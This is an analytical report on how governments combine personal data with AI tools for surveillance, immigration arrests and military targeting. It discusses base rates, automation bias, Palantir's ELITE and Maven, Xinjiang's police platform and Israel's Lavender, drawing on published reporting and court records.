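Among the phones that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His work included interviewing senior al-Qaeda leaders, including Osama bin Laden, The Intercept (2015) reported. A reporter who visits militants and a courier who carries their messages may travel in similar ways. The slide labeled Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda and gave him a watch list number, although it also noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. The Intercept found the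 basis for the label unclear, so it may not have come from the software.

The slides describe the results as preliminary and do not mention drone strikes. Nobody outside the government knows what the agency did with the scores, so the slides are not evidence for the deaths in Privacy International's title.

### Does AI answer the objection?

An LLM could provide the second check that the older systems lacked. It could read Zaidan's articles and recognize that his job explained his travels. It could look for other evidence about each flagged person and give no answer when it found too little. Checking 3 million people would cost $3 million to $12 million at the $1 to $4 per attempt that Lermen and colleagues paid to identify a forum user.

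For half of the remaining flags to be correct, the model would have to keep 90 percent of the terrorists flagged while clearing all but about one in 1,100 of the innocent people. Nobody has published a test showing that a model can do this.

The closest evidence concerns linking accounts rather than predicting crimes. In most of the tests by Lermen and colleagues, every person had a matching account for the system to find. In one, they added 5,000 Reddit users who had no match among the candidates, so the only right answer was none. They then calculated how precision would change if matches were rare:

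precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searches that have a true match. T is the share of those searches in which the system finds the match, and M is the share in which it names someone else. F is the share of searches without a match in which the system still names someone. When π is small, the result depends almost entirely on F.

The researchers report that if only one search in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find at least 9 percent of the true matches at 90 percent precision. In 100 million such searches, 10,000 would have a match, and at the 9 percent rate the system would find 900 of them. To keep 90 percent precision, it could give only 100 wrong names, so F can be no higher than about one in a million.

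A test on 5,000 people cannot measure a rate that low. The result must come from a cutoff at which the system named nobody for any of the 5,000. But if the true rate were one in 5,000, the test would still have a 37 percent chance of showing no errors. At that rate, the system would give 20,000 wrong names in the 100 million searches along with the 900 right ones, a precision of about 4 percent. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate varies a lot when matches are rare, and they call the broader claim a conjecture.

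Models tend to be overconfident when an operator asks how sure they are. Just Security cites a study in which five LLMs overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent. OpenAI warned in 2023 that GPT-4 could be "confidently wrong", and found that the model's confidence had matched its accuracy well until the training that turned it into a chatbot. Newer models may estimate their own accuracy better.

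An overconfident model can still be useful if its right answers get higher confidence scores than its wrong ones, because the operator can set a stricter cutoff. In Wen and Li's test, 89 to 97 percent of the high-confidence names were correct, but everyone in that test had a page about them on the web. If an agency used the same cutoff on a group in which most people could not be found online, a much larger share of the names would be wrong.

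### When more data repeats the same mistake

More data helps most with looking up a known person, because a newer record can correct an old address. It helps with linking records if it adds a detail that distinguishes people with similar records, such as the first names of twins. But copies of one broker's mistake add no evidence, and an AI model that retrieves several of them may count them as independent confirmation.

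Data brokers make many mistakes. In 2019 Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield tested the consumer profiles that 19 brokers sold to advertisers. On average, the profiles gave the correct gender only 42 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Many of those brokers inferred gender from web browsing, so the results are weak evidence about the accuracy of name and address files. Credit reports are more reliable, partly because US law lets people see and dispute them. Even so, the Federal Trade Commission found in 2013 that one person in five had an error on at least one of their three reports, and that one in 20 had errors that could make them pay more for a loan.

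Government files have errors too. The Reporters' Collective's *Algorithm's Snatch Welfare from Poor* describes software that at least half a dozen Indian states used to decide who was eligible for welfare. It listed living people as dead and poor people as well-off, and thousands lost food subsidies or pensions. A false death record can convince every office that receives a copy, so the victim may have to correct each copy separately.

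When an agency tries to predict conduct, more data also creates more coincidences. Suppose it looks for 1,000 suspicious patterns, such as buying fertilizer and then renting a van, and each pattern fits only one innocent person in 10,000. If the patterns are independent, about 9.5 percent of innocent people, or more than 28 million Americans, will fit at least one. Adding more purchases, trips and messages lets the agency define more patterns. Unless it has enough known cases to learn which patterns matter, its false alarms will increase faster than its correct detections.

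### The person who checks

Agencies often promise that a person will review the software's answers, but the review helps only if that person sometimes disagrees with them. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, makes that less likely.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested people on a simulated flight task in 1999. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right but failed to report a few events. They missed 41 percent of those events, even though the events showed on their instruments. Participants without the aid missed 3 percent.

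Training reduces the effect but does not remove it. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82 percent of the time when the rating was right, but only 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80 to 20 percent. Radiologists often learn later whether a patient had cancer, whereas an intelligence analyst may never find out whether a person on a watch list was dangerous.

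Analysts may also approve a flag because, as Just Security points out, they may fear blame for ignoring a flag more than for acting on a false one. If they approve every flag, the share that is correct stays at 0.1 percent.

### Arrests after face matches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurry picture from the shop's camera to his old driver's license photo. Police then showed a set of photos to a security contractor, who picked out Williams, but she had only watched the same video and had not seen the theft herself. Police held Williams for about 30 hours.

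When a face search returns a lookalike, a person who compares the lookalike with the same blurry picture is likely to make the same mistake, so the contractor's choice was not an independent check. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face match, and this time the victim himself had picked her photograph. He had seen the robber, but the software had already chosen a photograph of someone who resembled the robber. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the robber as pregnant.

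Police could have avoided either arrest by looking for evidence that did not depend on a face, such as where the suspect's phone had been. More data would have helped in that respect. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one.

By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed facial recognition matches. No reliable error rate exists, because police do not publish how many arrests follow such searches and often do not tell defendants about them. In England, according to an opinion column in BusinessDay, Alvi Choudhury spent ten hours in a cell after an algorithm named him as the suspect in a crime in a city he had never visited. The real suspect was younger, lighter-skinned and clean-shaven. According to the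 column, officers later admitted they knew he was the wrong man before they interviewed him, but they did not release him at that point.

### When any suspicion will do

The base-rate argument is most persuasive to an agency that wants to catch terrorists, because false alarms waste its time. An official who wants to intimidate critics may not mind false alarms, because three million flags would give him many people to choose from and a computer-generated reason to investigate each one.

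Someone who wants to misuse such a system may not need a false alarm. Just Security notes that the Trump administration has designated foreign groups as terrorist organizations, which creates openings to investigate Americans with even a weak connection to them. If everyone has 100 contacts and none of them overlap, one member of such a group is within two steps of 10,000 people. Every link could be accurate and almost all of those people harmless. Surveillance can also harm people it identifies correctly. During the Vietnam War, the US Army kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, and its targets included civil rights groups and antiwar demonstrators.

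Such an official could start with Joan, who has complained about the mayor, and search her records until he found a connection that sounded suspicious. He would not need to predict anything, because he would be looking up a known person, which is the task that more data helps most.

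## How have governments used combined data to track and detain people?

Immigration officers in the United States often know whom they want to arrest but not where the person lives. A health program or the tax agency may have a newer address than the immigration file. In March 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified records with one another as far as the law allows, and to seek data from state programs that receive federal money. The order's stated purpose was to find waste and fraud. Combining records can help with that. The Treasury reported in January 2025 that five months of access to Social Security's full death file had prevented or recovered about $31 million in improper payments. But by July 2025, immigration officers also had agreements to get addresses from the tax agency and from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

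### A map of deportation targets

In April 2025 ICE signed a $30 million contract with Palantir for ImmigrationOS, an extension of the case management system that the company has run for ICE since 2014. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026) says the system is intended for choosing whom to arrest, tracking who has left the country or overstayed a visa, and managing each deportation from start to finish. Feng and Stanley work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the campaign. Palantir was due to deliver a prototype in September 2025, and the contract runs for two years after that. There is little public evidence of how officers use the system.

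More is known about another Palantir product, an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement). 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described it in January 2026, drawing on internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's testimony. 404 Media then published a version of the user guide.

According to the guide, ELITE takes in data from the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, and from U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for visas and citizenship. It also uses a source called CLEAR, which Feng and Stanley think is a data broker's product for police. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, explains that generative AI extracts addresses from the text of arrest records and warrants, which saves officers from reading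 each document.

The app combines these records into a file on each person and shows the person on a map. An officer who selects someone sees a name, photograph, birth date, immigration number and last known address. IBTimes UK reported that the address has a confidence score from 0 to 100. ICE has not published any tests of these scores. If a score of 80 meant that the address was right 80 percent of the time, officers would go to the wrong home on one in five visits to addresses with that score.

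Officers can also use the map without a particular person in mind, to find places where many possible targets live. When they use it this way, a wrong record helps make a whole apartment building look promising, rather than just sending officers to one wrong address.

DHS first presumed that ELITE was "high-impact", then decided it was not. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) quotes the government's definition, which covers AI whose output is a "principal basis for decisions or actions" that significantly affect rights or safety. DHS says that people check the app's output. Feng and Stanley argue that the entry greatly understates what ELITE does. The rating is easier to defend for the AI that reads warrants than for the whole app, because officers in Oregon used the map to decide where to go.

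### The arrests in Woodburn

On October 30, 2025, ICE officers arrested a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A- in Woodburn, a farming town in Oregon. She sued, and at a December hearing the judge made the officers explain under oath how they had found the people they arrested.

One officer called ICE's ELITE app "kind of like Google Maps". It showed people with an "immigration nexus", which could simply mean that they had once dealt with the immigration authorities, so a legal immigrant who had become a citizen could have one. The officer said the app's leads were generally "not accurate", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*.

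The officers had gone to an apartment complex in Woodburn because of "intelligence" from ICE's Portland office. It is unclear how much of it came from ELITE. In a group chat, one officer called the place "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. The officers read out license plates at random to a colleague, who looked up the owners. When a man got into a white van whose plate matched someone on a target list, they followed it without checking whether he was the owner.

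An officer also photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for her face with an app called Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", but he was not sure it was her. A second search returned someone else. ICE took her to a detention center in Tacoma, Washington, and released her within days, after she asked a court to free her.

None of these tools established who she was. The officers could have investigated further after each result, but one agent testified that his team had verbal orders to make eight arrests a day. A quota gives officers a reason to accept a poor lead, because anyone they find at the scene may count toward it.

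Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote in February 2026 that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they expected to find farmworkers. He barred ICE from making immigration arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless the officer first has probable cause to believe the person is likely to escape before the officer can get one. ICE must also report regularly on its warrantless arrests, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The injunction does not forbid officers from using ELITE. The government argued that a January 2026 memo from ICE's acting director had already solved the problem, and it has appealed.

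### Following the Medicaid file

In June 2025, the government first gave immigration officials data on millions of Medicaid enrollees from a handful of states. A month later, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, agreed to let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) view the records of all 77 million enrollees every day, including their addresses and Social Security numbers. Neither agreement was announced publicly, according to The Independent's *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data*.

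Most people in the country illegally cannot enroll in ordinary Medicaid, but the program pays for their emergency care, and some states use their own money to cover children or pregnant women. Medicaid records therefore contain addresses that ICE may not have. Twenty-two states sued to stop the transfers of this data, and Judge Vince Chhabria blocked them in August 2025.

In December 2025 the judge let part of the Medicaid data sharing resume, finding that the law clearly authorized ICE to receive basic details, such as addresses, birth dates and immigration status, about people in the country illegally. In the states that had sued, ICE could not receive medical details, or data about citizens and legal immigrants. *ICE Is Using Medicaid Data to Find Out Where Immigrants Live* (Vollers, 2026) points out that the order placed no limits on data from the other 28 states.

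The new sharing could begin after January 5, 2026. On January 7, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. In April, Chhabria warned the government that "if the federal government cannot be sufficiently careful then it can't use the information". He suspended the sharing in late May, after officials admitted the errors.

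ICE was supposed to delete the January file. In July the Justice Department disclosed that CMS had accidentally sent it again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE said it had deleted the second copy without using it. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen ICE users still had the first copy. An ICE official told the court it was technically difficult to be sure of finding every version, according to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*.

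By then ICE had also sent the January file to Palantir over a Microsoft Teams chat. When the states asked how the government knew that Palantir had deleted it, the government answered that the file was gone from the chat, but deleting it there would not remove a copy that someone had already downloaded. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *ICE was ordered to delete Medicaid data on millions of people*. No outside check of that statement has been made public, and even a confirmed purge would not show whether anyone had first copied addresses from the file into another system.

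The latest ruling leaves the limits on ICE's use of Medicaid data unsettled. *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* (Lotshaw, 2026) reported on September 9 that Chhabria had told both sides to agree on the scope of his injunction. He was unsure how it should apply to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation. The government wants data on a much broader group, potentially everyone without permanent status. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reported that, in a separate case in New York, a judge refused to block a plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm.

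### Looking for noncitizens who vote

In 2026 DHS also compared voter lists with immigration records to look for people who had voted illegally as noncitizens, whether or not they had since become citizens. Some of the lists came from state and local governments. Where states refused to hand theirs over, the administration tried to get commercial versions. USCIS staff reviewed the matches and referred people to armed investigators, who visited them at home.

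Audits have consistently found that very few noncitizens vote, so even a low error rate can produce a list of suspected noncitizens that is mostly citizens. Suppose one registered voter in 10,000 is not a citizen and matching wrongly flags one citizen in 200. In a state with 10 million registered voters, the list would contain about 50,000 citizens and at most 1,000 noncitizens. Reviewers could remove many of the citizens if they had a reliable record to check, but no federal database shows who is a citizen. From late August, reviewers had at most 12 minutes per person, according to Boston 25 News' *Federal judge orders Trump administration to halt noncitizen voting investigation*.

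On October 21, 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín found that the data was flawed and that the visits had probably broken the law against voter intimidation. KJZZ's *Federal judge restricts DHS field operations looking for noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that she barred operations in nine states until the November 3 election if they rely wholly on the matches or target people whom officers should suspect are citizens. She delayed the order for two days so the government could appeal. A USCIS official had told her that his team checks each record by hand, that there was a "low possibility" of misidentifying a citizen, and that the need to enforce the law outweighed the remaining risk. He gave no error rate in the public parts of his statement. DHS says it does not plan to question people it believes to be citizens, but that does not protect a citizen whom its records list as a foreigner.

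### Xinjiang

US agencies combine files that were created separately. In Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China, the authorities built a collection system around the national identity number, which everyone already had. Residents show their identity card at checkpoints, when they buy fuel and when they register a phone. The number on the card links these records without the guesswork of matching names and birth dates.

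Police combine the records in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch obtained the app officers used with the platform, and Cure53, a German security company, reverse engineered it. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) presents the results and describes data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones. Officers entered much of the rest by hand during home visits, including people's blood type, religious practices and relatives abroad.

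The platform alerted officers when people broke its rules, for example by buying fuel for a car registered to someone else or using too much electricity at home. An officer would then visit, ask for an explanation and record whether the person seemed suspicious. For high electricity use, the app listed innocent reasons, such as a new appliance. Officers also searched phones for any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which hide what a person does online.

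Older software can apply rules like these. The hard part was collecting the data and sending an officer to every address, which China did with a very large number of police and officials. The app is therefore better evidence of what a state can do with simple software and many people than of what AI adds.

In one week of June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to official documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to camps that China calls vocational training centers, and put another 706 in criminal detention. China's embassy in London called the documents fabricated, though several experts judged them authentic.

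In 2020 Human Rights Watch analyzed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in the region. The platform had flagged a woman the organization calls Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. A researcher dialed the number and reached Ms. T's sister. Other entries mention people who had repeatedly switched off their phones or had studied the Quran decades earlier. Only about a tenth of the detainees were held for terrorism or extremism, and their entries rarely described violence.

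The Aksu list includes only people whom the authorities had detained, so it doesn't show how many others the platform flagged and officers cleared. An anonymous source provided the list, although details such as the sister's phone number support its authenticity. The call from abroad was real, and the platform had identified the right woman. If the aim was to find terrorists, the false alarm came from treating a call from a sister as a sign of terrorism.

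Chinese officials say that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since December 2016, and they credit their security measures. The terrorist threat was real. In 2014, attackers killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, and bombers killed dozens at a market in Ürümqi. But during the years without attacks, the government also had checkpoints on most main streets and detained perhaps a million people. Nobody can separate the platform's effect from the effect of those measures, and China does not let independent researchers investigate freely.

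### Chinese agencies and language models

The app that Human Rights Watch studied predates modern LLMs. Some of the newer evidence comes from companies whose models Chinese users have tried to use. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a monitoring tool. The tool was meant to search social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and report them to the Chinese authorities. It seemed to run on other companies' models, including a version of Meta's open-weight Llama.

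In October 2025 OpenAI described a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records and warn police about "high-risk" travelers. ChatGPT helped plan the work but had no access to the records, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built the system. Two months later, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that Chinese institutions were developing models to analyze public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages.

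These cases show that people working for Chinese agencies want LLMs to read posts and connect records, but not that a model has chosen anyone for detention. OpenAI also sees only its own users, not agencies that run open-weight models.

### Unit 8200's language model

About three million Palestinians live in the West Bank under Israeli military occupation. Israel can intercept much of their phone traffic, but the army has too few Arabic speakers to listen to it all. Its signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, tried to make up for this shortage with an LLM. The same unit built Lavender, a system for marking suspected militants in Gaza.

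+972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian described the project in March 2025. The unit had trained the model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it from private calls and messages. A person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 3,200 years to read that much. Existing models had been trained mostly on formal written Arabic and performed poorly on the dialects people speak on the phone. Former soldiers who worked at technology companies returned as reservists to help.

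The unit wanted a model that could answer an officer's questions about people under surveillance. The journalists relied on unnamed intelligence sources, but a former military technologist had also discussed the project publicly at a conference. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not confirm whether the army had deployed it.

Smaller language models were already in use, according to the same sources. One searched intercepted conversations for words that suggested a person might cause trouble. Another helped predict who might throw stones at soldiers during a raid. Software also translated conversations into Hebrew so commanders who knew no Arabic could read them and choose people to arrest. One source said a commander might want 100 arrests a month in his area. With a quota like this, as in Oregon, a long list of suspects can be more useful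 than an accurate one.

A mistranslation can be enough to get someone arrested. In 2017 Israeli police detained a Palestinian construction worker who had posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". According to Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Police released him after a few hours. A mistake might take longer to discover in administrative detention, in which Israel can hold people without trial on evidence they may not see. Israel held more than 3,000 people this way in early 2025.

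The army declined to discuss specific tools and did not give error rates for the models. It told the journalists that it uses various intelligence methods to stop attacks by hostile organizations, and that trained staff take part throughout to make the information as accurate as possible. Microsoft withdrew some services from the unit in September 2025, after reports that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's servers.

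Soldiers in the West Bank have also used face recognition. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that they photographed Palestinians with an app called Blue Wolf, which matched each face to a database. The app then showed a color indicating whether to arrest the person, detain them or let them go. Soldiers competed to take the most photographs. The army described the work as part of its fight against terrorism and its efforts to improve life for Palestinians. Faster checkpoints would benefit people who cross them every day, but the army has published no measurements of such a benefit.

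Israel's security service says it stopped about a thousand serious attacks in the West Bank and Jerusalem in 2024. Some of those plots were certainly real, but the service does not say how many it found through language models, or how many arrests turned up nothing. Collecting more data did not prevent the Hamas attack from Gaza in October 2023. Israel had obtained a version of the plan more than a year earlier, and an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that Hamas was rehearsing it, but a senior officer dismissed her warning. A language model might have found the plan sooner, but the officer would still have had to accept that the threat was real.

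### Effects on people who are not arrested

Surveillance can also change what other people do. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman examined whether face recognition reduces protest in China. They combined nearly three million government purchasing contracts with about 9,000 reports of local unrest. Local police bought more face recognition software after unrest.

Protests often die down without any new cameras, so comparing protests before and after those purchases would not be enough to show their effect. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had bought more face recognition. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more new software, including products for ordinary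 customers, so repression helped the industry grow.

The study is strong evidence that the purchases reduced visible protest, but it does not show how. Police may have arrested organizers, or people may have stayed home because they expected the cameras to recognize them. The protest data came from news reports, so a place that censored its news more heavily after buying cameras would look calmer than it was.

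Studies of self-censorship in democracies try to measure the second effect, mostly by using Snowden's leaks of June 2013 as a natural experiment. Penney compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", before and after the leaks. Traffic fell by 20 to 30 percent, depending on how the drop is measured, and kept declining, even though reading the articles was legal. Marthews and Tucker found that Google users in many countries made fewer searches for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

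The weakness of both studies is that interest in a topic also changes with the news. Articles on unrelated subjects did not show the same fall in Penney's data, so a general decline in Wikipedia traffic is an unlikely explanation. The effect may also depend on what researchers count. Preibusch found that the leaks raised interest in privacy only briefly and led to little lasting change in people's use of privacy tools, but someone can avoid a worrying search without installing new software.

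In a 2016 experiment, Stoycheff reminded some of the 255 participants that the government monitors the internet, then asked whether they would discuss US airstrikes on Facebook. People who thought the monitoring was justified became less willing to speak when they believed most others disagreed with them. The experiment measured only what participants said they would do.

Some people avoid a service because of the records it keeps. According to Vollers, a clinic in Chicago told the court in the Medicaid case that a patient had delayed her first prenatal visit until the last three months of her pregnancy because she feared that enrolling would put her husband at risk of deportation. By then she had complications that earlier visits could have addressed. Another mother would not apply for Medicaid for her child, a US citizen, in case ICE used the application to find her. The clinic's accounts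 don't show how many families have made the same choice. When families stay away, ICE also doesn't get the addresses it wanted from the files.

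## How is combined data used to choose military targets?

Armies now choose targets with software much like the map ICE used to send officers to Woodburn. The software combines records from many sources, shows the results in one place and leaves the decision to a person. Nobody can reverse a mistaken air strike, whereas ICE released the woman in Woodburn within days of arresting her.

### From a sensor to a strike

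The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for Project Maven. If a drone films a missile launcher parked among trees, a computer vision model (software trained to recognize objects in images) draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it. If a satellite also detects the launcher's radio, Maven shows both detections on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilians.

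US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its map in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Unnamed people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. If the launcher becomes a target, the software lists the aircraft and missiles that could hit it, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on video, all from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to need eight or nine systems for this and moved detections between them by hand.

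Maven's computer vision identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer models may do better. The figures also don't separate objects Maven missed from those it labeled wrongly. This distinction matters because a wrong label can get a farmer's truck bombed if the analyst doesn't correct it, whereas a missed launcher is left intact.

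### What language models add

Since late 2024, Maven has included an LLM that can help officers answer questions such as which launchers moved last night or which ones protect a particular airfield. The LLM was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon decided to replace after a contract dispute. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officers can ask for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

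The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Maven also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Automating the legal assessment is a bigger change than speeding up searches, because a strike's legality depends partly on weighing the target's importance against the harm to nearby civilians.

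Much of the public account comes from people with a stake in the system. CSIS's description of the individual LLM tools relies on unpublished Palantir documents and the company's demonstrations, which show what Palantir offers but not how well it works. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, told Manson that LLMs make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Multiplied together, those gains would make targeting 50 times as fast, but no published measurements accompany the claim.

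### A thousand targets in a day

The best public measure of Maven's effect is still a result from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. The corps's cell of about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 that served in the 2003 Iraq war.

Drew Cukor's rough figures cast doubt on CSIS's claim that this speed involves no loss of judgment. If analysts spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis, 2,000 of them did as much analysis as 60 people could do full-time. Twenty people, even with no data to gather, would have only a third as much time to think about each target. On these figures, faster data gathering cannot fully explain the reduction in staff. However, software now does some of the analysis, and Cukor was not describing this particular cell.

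US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Reviewing 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 125 people an eight-hour shift. But Central Command had reviewed targets before the war, so the number of strikes in a day does not show how long anyone spent on each target.

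Striking more targets leads to more mistakes even if every review is as careful as before. If 1 percent of the 13,000 targets were wrong, US forces struck 130 places they should not have. An army that strikes ten times as many targets has to cut its error rate by 90 percent to keep the number of mistakes from rising.

### Lavender

A militant out of uniform looks like a civilian, so an army that wants to find him needs personal data, such as his calls, contacts, address and movements. By contrast, an analyst can often confirm a missile launcher from a picture, without knowing who owns it.

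Israel has reportedly used AI to find buildings and people to target in Gaza. Common Dreams describes the Gospel, which proposes dozens of buildings to bomb in a day, and Lavender, which marks individuals. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024, explained how Lavender worked. Its reporter, Yuval Abraham, interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to the officers, Lavender was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The commander of Unit 8200 had described a similar machine in a 2021 book published under a pen name. His examples of suspicious signs included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. The last two mean much less in a war, because families who flee the bombing also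 change addresses and lose their phones.

Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged 90 percent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants.

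A precision of 90 percent is far higher than SKYNET could have achieved in Pakistan, and much of the difference comes from the base rate. About 2.2 million people lived in Gaza. If 33,300 of the marked people were militants, they made up about one in 66 residents. Taipale assumed one terrorist per 100,000 Americans. At Gaza's base rate, Lavender could wrongly mark one in every 590 of the other residents, and 90 percent of the people it marked would still be militants.

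The 90 percent figure also depends on what counts as a militant. According to the sources, the training data included some civil defense workers, and the number of people marked changed whenever the army moved the cutoff. One officer blamed most of Lavender's mistakes on phones that militants had given to other people, such as relatives.

The Conversation reports that a third system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a man marked as a target returned home, often to his family. A strike based on that alert relied on two inferences, that the man was a militant and that he was the person at home. If each inference were right 90 percent of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right only 81 percent of the time. The sources also said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, deaths that more accurate software would not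 have prevented.

The Israeli army denies the central claims. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify each target. No outside investigator has examined the software or the records of who approved each strike, so the public has only the conflicting accounts of the army and the six officers.

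### What counts as human review

One officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that Lavender had marked a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. This check catches a mistake only when the software has marked a woman, so it would miss a militant's brother or another man who now has the militant's phone.

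A tenth of the sampled names were wrong, so effective reviewers should have rejected about that share. Rejection rates would therefore be better evidence of how well human review works than an assurance that a person approves every strike, but neither the Israeli nor the US military publishes them.

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that Maven does not turn raw data into a finished, approved target. Its AI tools perform separate tasks, such as identifying objects or estimating civilian casualties, and commanders remain accountable for the result. But several Western militaries define the human involvement they require in flexible terms such as "appropriate", which don't specify a minimum time an officer must spend looking at a target or what evidence the officer must see.

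According to Klare, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, another British think tank, warned that approval could become "a mere formality". The experiments on automation bias support her concern. David Leslie, an ethics professor, says officers may also feel detached from a strike when a machine has done the analysis.

These objections are strongest against Lavender, where the reported check could not detect the most common mistake. An analyst may need only a few seconds to check a clear picture of a launcher, but more time would help little if the only picture were an old one of a building that has since become a school.

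### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The site had once been part of a military compound. By the time of the strike, walls separated it from the rest, and it had its own entrances and a playground. A US intelligence analyst had recorded the changes in 2019, but in a program that did not connect to the military's main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, says staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its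 replacement is years late.

In March 2026, officials told *The New York Times* that the strike was probably "human error in wartime" and unlikely to have resulted from new technology. But Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a later Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's internal investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and heavy dependence on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The order for an overwhelming opening assault had also left less time to finalize targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians.

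Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if that is right, the staff's reliance on Maven was a problem because they left it to do a check that Palantir says was not the company's responsibility.

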